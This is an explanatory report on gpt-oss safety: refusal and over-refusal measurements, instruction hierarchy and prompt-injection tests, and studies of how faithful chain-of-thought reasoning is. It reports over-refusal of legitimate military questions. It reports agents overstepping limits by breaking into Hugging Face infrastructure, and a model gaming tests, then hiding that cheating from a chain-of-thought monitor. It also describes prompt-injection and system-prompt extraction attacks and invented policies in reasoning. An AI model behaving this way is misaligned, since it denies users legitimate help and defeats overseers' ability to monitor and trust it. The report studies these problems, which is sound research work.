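| Muse Glimmer | 85.7% | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.1% | 4.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 80.6% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8% | 1.7% |

gpt-oss-120b still ranks third of the thirteen on harmful requests, more than a year after its release, which is a good result for an old and fairly small model. But Nemotron 3 Ultra comes within four points of it while refusing far fewer ordinary prompts, so the trade-off is not a fixed one. Beam does better on both counts, although Reflection AI wrote the harmful-request test and used it while training Beam. Beam also failed to help with 18.5% of the harmless requests in that test, which deal with sensitive subjects.

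Reflection AI's test fails a model that answers a harmful request in general terms, even if it leaves out the dangerous details, whereas OpenAI's not_unsafe could count that answer as a pass. This stricter rule may help explain why gpt-oss-120b did relatively poorly on self-harm, refusing or redirecting only 72.3% of harmful requests, although it had scored above 0.9 on both self-harm categories in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. On copyright, its rate was 88.5%, the highest of any model in its original form, which fits the complaint about song lyrics.

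A model's average refusal rate on everyday prompts can be much lower than its rate in a particular field. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions about military work. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI help, aiming for realistic and common questions that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers first searched each reply for typical refusal phrases, then used a judge model to check whether it was a refusal, a vague deflection or an admission of ignorance.

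gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the questions and gpt-oss-120b refused 96.7%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, refused 25.8%, and Google's open Gemma 3 27B refused 48.9%. OpenAI's closed models were nearly as reluctant as gpt-oss, with 87.3% for GPT-4.1 and 95.2% for GPT-5.2.

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military language models and so has an interest in showing that general ones refuse too much. They also chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the 97% refusal rate doesn't show how often the gpt-oss models would refuse a soldier's typical question. The comparison between models is more useful, because some models answered most of the questions while the gpt-oss models answered about 3%.

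FitzGerald and colleagues created a second set of questions by asking gpt-oss-120b to write legitimate military questions that a model might consider unsafe, then using the same model to filter out any that concerned illegal activities. When tested, gpt-oss-120b refused 98.9% of the remaining 1,047 questions. A high rate was expected, because the model had been told to write questions that would provoke refusals. Still, it seems able to judge that a question has a lawful purpose when filtering, yet refuse the same question when asked to answer it.

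Whether these refusals count as over-refusal depends on a policy that OpenAI has not published. A model can't check that the person asking about explosives is a soldier, so a policy might reasonably require it to refuse everyone. In these tests, gpt-oss refused more than most open models, by a small margin on everyday prompts and a very large one on some sensitive subjects.

### Weak knowledge and faulty hosting

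Some of the early disappointment was about how few facts the gpt-oss models know for their size, which has nothing to do with safety training. OpenAI reports in the model card that, without web access, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 16.8% of the roughly 4,000 short factual questions in SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b 6.7%, and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI attributes the lower scores to smaller models knowing less about the world. Several users suspected that OpenAI had trained the models largely on artificial text, partly to avoid copyright trouble, but they offered no direct evidence.

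A model may leave a question unanswered because it lacks the fact or because it declines to give it, and either or both could explain the song lyrics. On SimpleQA, the models mostly gave wrong answers when they lacked the fact. gpt-oss-120b was wrong on 78.2% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on 91.4%, so counting correct answers too, each attempted at least 95%. On PersonQA, which asks about people using public facts, gpt-oss-120b left about 21% of the questions unanswered and gpt-oss-20b about 31%. This could be due to caution about privacy or simple uncertainty, and o4-mini left a similar share unanswered.

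FitzGerald and colleagues separated refusals from lack of knowledge more directly by giving admissions of ignorance their own category. These admissions made up 0.2% of gpt-oss-120b's replies to the veterans' questions and none of gpt-oss-20b's, so weak knowledge can't explain the models' refusals to answer them.

Early hosting problems also affected people's impressions. Anyone can host the models, and the same weights can perform differently if a host sets up the message format or tools incorrectly. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who ran WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% when OpenRouter chose the host and 40.2% when the researcher chose one, while gpt-oss-20b scored 30.0% and 35.9%.

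OpenAI later added a compatibility test to its gpt-oss code so that hosts could check their set-ups. Willison (2025) notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had updated its comparison of hosts by 20 August to reflect repairs. These comparisons measured ability, not refusals, so it is unclear how many early refusals came from a bad set-up. Reflection AI and FitzGerald and colleagues published their measurements in 2026, long after the repairs, and still found high refusal rates.

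### Safe completions

OpenAI had already developed a possible remedy for over-refusal, called safe completions, when it released gpt-oss. The first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper on the method is dated 7 August 2025, two days after gpt-oss came out and the same day as GPT-5. Instead of training the model only to comply or refuse, OpenAI first fine-tunes it to choose between a full answer, general guidance without actionable details, and a refusal with a brief explanation and a suggested alternative. It then trains the model using a score that multiplies helpfulness by safety.

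This required a new policy as well as a new score. Under OpenAI's earlier rules on illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. Under the new rules, the test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks about car thieves' most effective methods, and the model may now describe well-known ones in broad terms. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the policy would otherwise allow such general information.

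To check the automatic graders' results, OpenAI had outside reviewers compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement and without seeing the company's policy. In the controlled comparison, where the two models differed only in safety training, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

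This is good evidence that people prefer the newer style of response, but weaker evidence that the method reduces over-refusal. OpenAI's automatic graders scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal and 2 for a reply that doesn't do the task but offers safety advice, so a model can gain a point by refusing more constructively. The largest improvement, more than a full point, came on malicious prompts, where one would expect better-worded refusals. On benign prompts, where over-refusal would show up, the controlled comparison found only a small gain.

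GPT-5 can also be less forthcoming than its predecessor, o3. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded question about igniting a firework material, while GPT-5 declined to give the figures and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. That is safer if the user is building a bomb, but less useful to a professional preparing a display.

Other researchers have since also trained models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this growing body of work and proposes a way to add constructive alternatives to refusals while a model is running.

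In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says only that it taught the models to refuse, not whether it used safe completions, but the military tests offer some indirect evidence. FitzGerald and colleagues counted a reply as a deflection if it gave only a general answer or changed the subject, and a model trained with safe completions should give general answers fairly often. The table shows how often OpenAI's models deflected on the three sets of questions. The third set is 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, written by other models.

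| Model | Veterans' questions | Questions by gpt-oss-120b | Variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.2% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.8% | 11.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Like GPT-4.1, which came out before safe completions, the gpt-oss models almost never gave a partial answer that the researchers could detect. The GPT-5 models did so more often, particularly on the second set. This suggests that gpt-oss had the older training, though the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The newer training probably would not have helped the veterans much, since all three GPT-5 models still refused about 95% or more of the veterans' questions.

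## Whose instructions does gpt-oss follow when they conflict?

A model in a working product has to handle conflicting instructions. The company that hosts it may set general rules, a developer who builds an app on it adds more, and then a user types a request. If the model can search the web or read e-mail, it also takes in text written by strangers. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. If it gives every part equal authority, anyone who can add text can take control of the model.

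### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates the problem with an assistant that reads a user's e-mail and obeys an instruction in one message to forward the whole inbox to that message's sender. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the model should only process. The paper compares the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposes the same for messages. System messages, which then came from an app's developer, would outrank user messages, which would outrank text from tools such as a search engine.

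gpt-oss should still follow lower-ranked instructions when they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but it should ignore a user who tells it to sell a car for $1.

The researchers made separate training data for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread them over messages of different ranks. The model learned to write the same poem as if the whole request had been in the highest-ranked message. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that left nothing sensible to do. In a translation task, for example, the model should translate any instructions in the text rather than follow them. To generate good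 answers for such tasks, the researchers told a model not to follow instructions in the text, then deleted this warning from the training examples. Deliberative alignment later used the same method with safety policies.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a similar version that had no hierarchy training. The training improved resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63%, the largest gain. It also improved resistance to kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks, by up to 34%. Explaining the ranking in the system message instead worked much less well. The trained model followed most compatible instructions almost as often as the other version, but it did worse on two sets of harmless prompts built to resemble attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, but OpenAI kept the idea of a hierarchy and added ranks to it.

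### How gpt-oss ranks messages

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own message format, harmony. Every message has a role, and the roles rank, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message sets the reasoning effort and switches on the built-in browsing and Python tools. A hosting company can write the system message and let its customers, the app developers, write the developer message. Assistant messages contain the model's own earlier output, and tool messages contain the results of web searches and code.

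Each message the model writes also has a channel. The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, the commentary channel holds calls to a developer's functions, and the final channel holds the answer for the user. The surrounding software uses channels to determine what to display, and they play no part in the ranking.

To teach the ranking, OpenAI collected examples in which roles conflict and trained the models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. The model card doesn't give the number of examples, and it describes this training only for the top three roles.

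Suppose a recipe site uses gpt-oss with a developer message that requires all quantities to be in metric units. A user asks for a pancake recipe in cups, written as a rhyme. Only the request for cups conflicts with the developer's rule. The model should work this out in the analysis channel, then give a rhyming recipe in grams and millilitres in the final channel. It could add that the site uses metric units. If the model looked up a recipe online and the page contained an instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain brand of pan, it should ignore that instruction.

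Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, give a formal version of the rule in *IH-Challenge*. Start with *B₀*, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from the highest to the lowest. If *Cᵢ* is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ* if at least one reply is in both sets, and *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁* otherwise.

On the recipe site, the developer's rule excludes every reply that uses cups. None of the remaining replies can satisfy the user's request for cups, so that request has no effect, but the request for a rhyme still narrows the set. Taken literally, the formula treats all the user's requests as one set, so the request for a rhyme would be ignored along with the request for cups. Applying the formula to one instruction at a time makes more sense.

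### OpenAI's conflict tests

The model card reports six tests in which a user tries to override a higher-ranked message. In the extraction test, the user tries to get the model to reveal its exact system message. In the hijacking test, the user tries to make it say "access granted", which the system message forbids unless the user meets a secret condition. In the other four tests, a rule in either the system message or the developer message protects a phrase or a password. A higher score means the model followed the higher-ranked instruction more often.

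| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of the system message | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Hijacking ("access granted") | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Phrase, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Password, rule in system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Phrase, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Password, rule in developer message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

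o4-mini did best in five of the six. The exception is the password in the developer message, which gpt-oss-120b protected every time. Some of the other gaps are tiny, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, but the gap on extraction is enormous. gpt-oss-120b failed in 168 of every 1,000 attempts and o4-mini in 7, a 24-fold difference.

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was worse at protecting a phrase when the rule was in the developer message instead of the system message. Its score fell from 0.793 to 0.661, while gpt-oss-120b's score hardly changed. App developers normally write their rules in the developer message, so the lower score is the relevant one for anyone building on gpt-oss-20b.

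Both models protected passwords better than phrases. A password looks like something to keep secret, whereas "access granted" is an ordinary phrase apart from the rule against saying it. Guo and colleagues warn that a model can learn the shortcut of refusing whenever a password comes up. The card has no matching test in which the model is free to reveal the password, so its results can't rule this out.

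More importantly, no test sets a system message against a developer message. OpenAI said it did this training because developers might use their own messages to get around the models' guardrails, but the attacker in all six tests is a user. There is also no published score for instructions hidden in tool output.

### What the shortfall means for a developer

OpenAI acknowledges that both models "generally underperform" o4-mini on these tests and says more research is needed to understand why. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the smaller gpt-oss model did better than the larger one on extraction. Both models roughly matched o4-mini against the known jailbreaks in StrongReject, so the weakness is specific to attempts to override other people's instructions. OpenAI concludes that a system message may be less effective as a safeguard against jailbreaks in gpt-oss than in o4-mini.

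This matters most for rules that have nothing to do with OpenAI's safety policies. The developer of a tutoring app might tell the model to give hints but never the final answer. Policies on weapons or hate speech wouldn't stop a pupil from getting the answer, so the developer's message is the only protection inside the model. Developers using gpt-oss should assume that some users will get past such a rule and read the message that contains it, so they should keep passwords and discount codes out of that message.

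OpenAI replies that developers can fine-tune either model to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. But developers can do this only after encountering a jailbreak, and they need training examples, computing power and a way to check that the model is still helpful. A developer who rents gpt-oss from a hosting company may not be able to change the weights. Careless training can also make a model handle harmless requests worse. When Guo and colleagues trained a later model without tasks that penalise needless refusal, its average score on harmless requests was 0.831, compared with 0.950 with those tasks.

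A simpler measure that may help is telling the model in the system message to ignore attempts to override its rules. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*, though not gpt-oss. When users directly asked the models to break a system rule, the models followed the rule 78.3% of the time on average if the system message only stated it, and 93.2% of the time if the message also told them to ignore attempts to override it.

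A developer can also have a model check each reply before the user sees it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), Kariyappa and Suh of NVIDIA explain why this could work. They gave Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B a system message that required English, added some unrelated conversation and then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange, and never after eight. But it was almost always right when asked only whether there was a conflict, or whether a reply broke the rule. To use this ability, they had the model review and rewrite its own drafts. With GPT-5.3, this kind of monitoring reduced violations by up to 86% for fixed attacks, but only 45% for attacks that adapted to the defence.

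### The person who writes every role

The ranking works as a safeguard only when different people control different roles. On a hosted service, the company's software writes the system message, adds the developer's message and labels whatever the user types as a user message. The user can contradict the higher-ranked messages but can't edit them. This makes the training useful to the host and the developer, even if it sometimes fails.

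Someone who runs gpt-oss at home writes the system, developer and user messages and can also supply the tool output, so there is no other party whose instructions the model could follow instead. They can delete any rule they dislike from the system message. The model's resistance to a harmful request then depends on the refusals OpenAI trained into the weights, which they can also alter.

Training a model to follow the ranking more strictly would not help OpenAI here, because it makes the model more obedient to whoever writes the top message. That obedience can be a problem on hosted services too. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), University of Zurich researchers who study training methods for the hierarchy, warn that a company could use the same training to put its commercial interests above its users' well-being, for instance by making a model hide a product's flaws.

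### Independent measurements

OpenAI's tests all involve somebody trying to trick the model. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava studied more ordinary conflicts between instructions in 14 open-weight models, including both gpt-oss models. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, up to five sources each ask for a different naming style for data fields, and the reply can follow only one. Other scenarios concern where to save a file or which tool to call first. Code scored every reply, so no judge model could introduce errors.

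The researchers put an operator's policy in the developer message for gpt-oss and the system message for the Qwen models, then contradicted it in a later user message, tool result or saved note. Among replies that followed either the policy or the later instruction, the gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy, while every Qwen model mostly followed the later instruction. Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned off followed the policy only 6% of the time. The comparison can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's training, but it is the best independent evidence that gpt-oss gives some weight to the ranking when nobody is attacking the model.

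The role label may not fully explain which instruction gpt-oss follows. In the tasks about tools and files, Laddha and colleagues also sent the same policy first as a user message, with a line of text identifying it as the operator's. Every model, including gpt-oss, followed the policy more often that way, by at least six percentage points. If a higher role simply gave an instruction more force, the models should have followed the policy less often when it came as a user message.

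The order of instructions within a message also had a strong effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same system or developer message, no model followed the second more than 36% of the time. OpenAI's written version of the hierarchy, which Guo and colleagues gave to a monitoring model in 2026, instead gives priority to the later of two equally ranked instructions. Deleting an old rule is therefore safer than adding a correction further down, which may have no effect. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the models' replies to conflicts between two sources mentioned the disagreement or hedged about it, so users may never notice the conflict.

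Tool output has the lowest priority when instructions conflict. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that gpt-oss-20b followed ordinary instructions planted in tool output in 26% of trials, compared with 0–2% for the other models tested. It also found that models infer who wrote a text more from its wording than from its role label.

Tool output is a weak point for many models. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models on average followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of conflicts, but followed the user over tool output in only 69.6%. Open-weight models averaged 78.6% and 55.5%. But Gemma 4 31B scored 95.6% and 93.0% with reasoning turned on, so an open-weight model can follow the ranking about as well as most closed ones.

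### Later training methods

Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge is OpenAI's own attempt to train models to follow the ranking more reliably, using reinforcement learning. The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict. For example, a system message might require the word "kiwi" in every reply. A short program can check this, which avoids relying on a judge model that might make mistakes. During training, another model without safety guardrails writes messages that conflict with the rule, tries them on the model being trained and revises them when they fail. Some tasks instead reward the model for answering a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as repeating a password that the system message says is not confidential.

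The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a monitor that checked the trained model's replies lowered the attackers' success rate to 7.1%. The trained model did worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

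The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. This conflict, which is missing from the gpt-oss model card, is the one that matters to a hosting company that wants its general rules to hold whatever its customers write.

Bolliger and Jäger worked on finer distinctions between ranks in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They used five levels, numbered from 0 for a platform's rules to 4 for data and tool output. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In each pair here, one reply follows the higher-ranked instruction and the other follows the lower-ranked one. The method demands a larger margin between the two when the violation is more serious:

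*margin = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)*,

where *i* is the level that should win and *j* is the level that conflicts with it. If tool output overrides a platform rule, the margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. If it overrides a user's request, the margin is only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3.

With this training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, resolved 83.8% of conflicts correctly, up from 24.5%. The starting figure is misleadingly low because the untrained model had never seen the new markers between levels and left about half of the prompts unanswered. On plain-text versions of the same conflicts, its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 79.3%. Ordinary preference training reached 81.4%, so the varying margin added little accuracy, but it cut needless refusals from 12.0% to 5.7%. Neighbouring levels remained the hardest to tell apart. The researchers trained one model, once per method, and wrote the main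 tests themselves.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a goal, such as summarising a paper, from a constraint, such as using exactly three bullet points. The researchers found that two training datasets, OpenAI's IH-Challenge and a similar one from NVIDIA, had no examples in which two goals conflict, so they made 9,544 from simple text operations. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user tells it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The correct reply only puts the user's message inside the tags.

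These exercises improved results on four existing benchmarks, even though they look nothing like ordinary use. The researchers measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without it, and the average share rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. In a few cases, a model did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers take as a sign of excessive caution. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

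Chen and colleagues also describe a recent incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Some of them had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. The harmony format has no separate role for other agents, so a developer who connects several copies of gpt-oss has to choose what rank to give their messages.

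None of these three groups trained gpt-oss. But OpenAI has published the IH-Challenge tasks and their grading code, so its 2025 advice to fine-tune the models for robustness is easier to follow now than when gpt-oss came out.

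## What does the visible reasoning reveal about how the model decides?

OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought of the reasoning models it hosts. Users of o1, for example, saw only a model-written summary. Outsiders who wanted to learn how these models reasoned about policy mostly had to rely on samples that OpenAI chose to publish. In one sample, which OpenAI used to introduce deliberative alignment, a user asks o1 for help with hiding payments from the police. The chain of thought includes the line "Let's check the policy" and the conclusion that the user wants help with breaking the law, and o1 then refuses in one sentence. With gpt-oss, anyone can read the whole chain of thought for any request.

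### A typical refusal

When gpt-oss refuses a request, such as one to forge a doctor's note for an employer, it typically restates the request in its reasoning, calls it disallowed, often because of "policy", and ends with a line such as "We must refuse." The user then gets a short apology. In tests of gpt-oss-20b, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab found that about 75% of refusals mentioned policy, compared with about 30% of the answers in which the model complied.

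The model has no policy text in its prompt when it states a rule in its reasoning. Deliberative alignment removes the policies from the training prompts, and people who run gpt-oss don't normally supply them. The model instead generates the likely wording of a rule from what it learned in training, and the result may be accurate, garbled or made up. Readers can't easily check it. OpenAI says it aimed to align the models with its Model Spec, which is public, but the policies it used to train its o-series models were internal.

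In some cases, Roe and colleagues saw gpt-oss-20b invent an entire policy, including one that listed extremist propaganda as allowed content. The reasoning was as orderly as usual, but it relied on a false rule and led the model to comply. o1-preview's invented rules had led it to withhold information, so invented rules can make a model either more restrictive or more permissive. The researchers were trying to make the model fail, so their examples don't show how often it invents policies in ordinary use, but they do show that a rule quoted in the chain of thought may not exist. A developer who wants to know what gpt-oss refuses will learn more by testing it than by collecting the rules it cites.

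### Three possible explanations

At least three things could explain why policy comes up so much more often in refusals. Recalling the policy might cause the model to refuse. The model might instead be set to refuse before it writes anything, in which case the reasoning doesn't affect the decision. Or the model might be repeating wording that accompanied refusals in its training examples.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the forged doctor's note. If the reasoning causes the refusal, changing the reasoning should often change the answer. If the decision comes first, the answer should be predictable from the model's internal state before the reasoning starts, and later sentences should make little difference. If the reasoning is a script, it should be similar across refusals, and the model should sometimes recite it without acting on it.

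gpt-oss's refusals are worded very uniformly, but scripted reasoning can still affect a decision. A pilot may recite a checklist out of habit and still abort a take-off because of an item on it. Uniform wording alone is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect.

### Tests on gpt-oss and similar models

The most direct test is in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). The Princeton researchers gave gpt-oss-20b and three other open-weight reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones, many of which looked harmful. Four classifier models then voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

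The researchers recorded the model's internal numbers at the first token of its chain of thought and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from them whether the model would refuse or comply. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe had an AUROC of 0.939, meaning that it would correctly rank a prompt that ended in refusal against one that ended in compliance about 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a classifier given only the first word scored 0.601. The signal was weak through most of the user's prompt and rose sharply near the end, just before the model began to write.

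This is strong evidence that the model starts with a leaning, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. Some requests are so plainly forbidden that careful reasoning would always reach the same answer, which would be just as predictable. Ri and colleagues accept this, so they also tested the effect of interfering with the reasoning.

They cut each chain of thought short at several points and generated eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

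*variance = 4q(1 − q)*,

averaged over the chains of thought. It is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 0.44. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 for all four models. The remaining 80% rarely changed the outcome, although the first fifth could still have influenced it.

The researchers compared answers with and without reasoning, generating 32 of each per prompt. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Reasoning changed some decisions, but it didn't make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It made gpt-oss-20b more cautious with both and the other three models more compliant with both.

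They also looked for moments when the reasoning changed direction, for instance from "this is allowed" to "this is disallowed". For each one, they generated 100 answers from just before the change and 100 from just after it to see whether the share of refusals differed. The table shows the average number of changes per chain of thought and how each model handled the prompts. The last column is the number of meaningful changes divided by the total.

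| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Changes of direction | Changes that affected the answer | Share that affected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

gpt-oss-20b changed direction least often, but its changes were the most likely to matter. Even so, nearly three-quarters of them had no detectable effect. Across the four models, about three-quarters of all changes came when at least 95% of the answers already pointed one way. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always pushed the answer in the direction that the text suggested, so the reasoning isn't pure decoration.

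Two methods that insert safety reminders into gpt-oss-20b's reasoning had little effect. They reduced its compliance with harmful prompts by only four or five percentage points and increased its refusals of harmless ones by about four. Fine-tuning it on STAR-1, a public set of about 1,000 examples of policy-based reasoning, had a much larger effect, mostly for the worse. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 44.9% to 14.8%, but compliance with harmful ones rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, so training a model to write about policy evidently doesn't ensure that it will follow the policy.

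All four models are fairly small, and the best evidence on the larger gpt-oss model concerns exam questions instead of refusals. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the multiple-choice answers of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, and compared them with a monitor, another language model that read the chain of thought and tried to tell which answer it had reached. On questions that mainly test recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the monitor could. The researchers call this reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided.

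On difficult science questions, the probes and the monitor improved at more similar rates. The difference between their rates fell from 0.417 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that its reasoning on hard questions was almost entirely genuine. For gpt-oss-120b it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227. If refusals work in a similar way, the reasoning should matter least for a request like the forged doctor's note and most for one on which the policy leaves real doubt, though nobody has yet shown this for gpt-oss.

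Studies of other models provide some evidence that written reasoning can affect refusals late in the process. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track models' internal tendency to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this tendency dropped sharply at the end of the chain of thought, and cutting the reasoning short made them refuse more often. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the chain of thought of a small DeepSeek model interfered with attempts to control its refusals through its internal activations alone. This suggests the text has some effect, but the researchers didn't test whether removing the ethical reasoning would make the model comply more often.

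On this evidence, gpt-oss-20b usually leans strongly towards either refusing or complying before it writes anything, and its reasoning changes the outcome in a minority of cases. The familiar wording is probably a learned script that sometimes influences the answer. This is much less deliberation than the name "deliberative alignment" suggests.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Roe and colleagues found one case in which gpt-oss-20b concluded in its reasoning that a question was allowed and planned a short reply, but then refused to answer. The stated reasoning can't have caused this refusal, at least not in the way it appears to, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

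*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was inconsistent with its answer in 10.0% of cases on an evaluation called MORU, compared with 0.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most of these cases, the reasoning was too thin to have plausibly produced the answer, rather than outright contradicting it. On tests of a model's awareness of its own situation, gpt-oss-120b's rate was 2.0% to 7.0%, while Gemini's reached 26.0%. The problem seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so these rates can't be applied to refusals.

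A model's reasoning can also be more or less safe than its answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes failures in which a model works through dangerous details and then refuses, and others in which the reasoning looks harmless but the answer is dangerous. The second kind is more worrying for anyone who monitors only the reasoning, which may contain no sign of danger.

*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports that 25.2% of responses on the StrongREJECT benchmark combined a safe answer with unsafe reasoning. This percentage is uncertain because the automatic judges were less reliable on reasoning than on answers. Unsafe reasoning can also be consistent with a refusal, since a model may spell out what the user wants in more detail than it should and then decide not to help.

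### Is deliberative alignment "deep"?

Most of the experiments in Pathmanathan and Huang's April 2026 paper, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, concern what training on reasoning fails to change, although the paper seems at first to contradict the Princeton results. It starts from the idea that this training produces "deep" safety, in contrast to older refusal training, which researchers have called shallow because it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

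The researchers didn't test gpt-oss. The teachers were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 distilled family, with up to 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The students were four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, plus small Llama and Gemma models. The researchers attribute the students' unsafe answers to the base models (the students before this training) because the trained students' internal states were more like the base models' on those answers.

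The unsafe answers still tended to contain the kind of reasoning the students had learned from their teachers. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write safety reasoning without reliably learning to act on it. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the problem. After that stage, choosing from eight answers the one least like the base model's still reduced successful attacks by 22% to 48% on average, depending on the benchmark.

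But similar internal states don't prove where a behaviour came from. The researchers also used a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, which may leave more of the old behaviour in place than OpenAI's training did. But their student models began as ordinary chat models, which usually have some safety training. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which has more unsafe behaviour that could carry over.

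The students often answered a prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on another. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome seldom changed once the reasoning was under way. Both findings can be true if chance mainly affects how the reasoning starts.

### Why OpenAI left the reasoning alone

OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on gpt-oss's chain of thought, a decision that followed from research it had published in March 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) studied an OpenAI reasoning model as it trained on programming tasks. The model had learned to cheat by making the tests pass without writing working code, and its chain of thought often included this plan. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of instances of two widespread cheats, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the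 model's actions and outputs.

Baker and colleagues penalised a less advanced model for thinking about cheating by making the monitor's verdict part of its training score. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor lost the evidence it needed.

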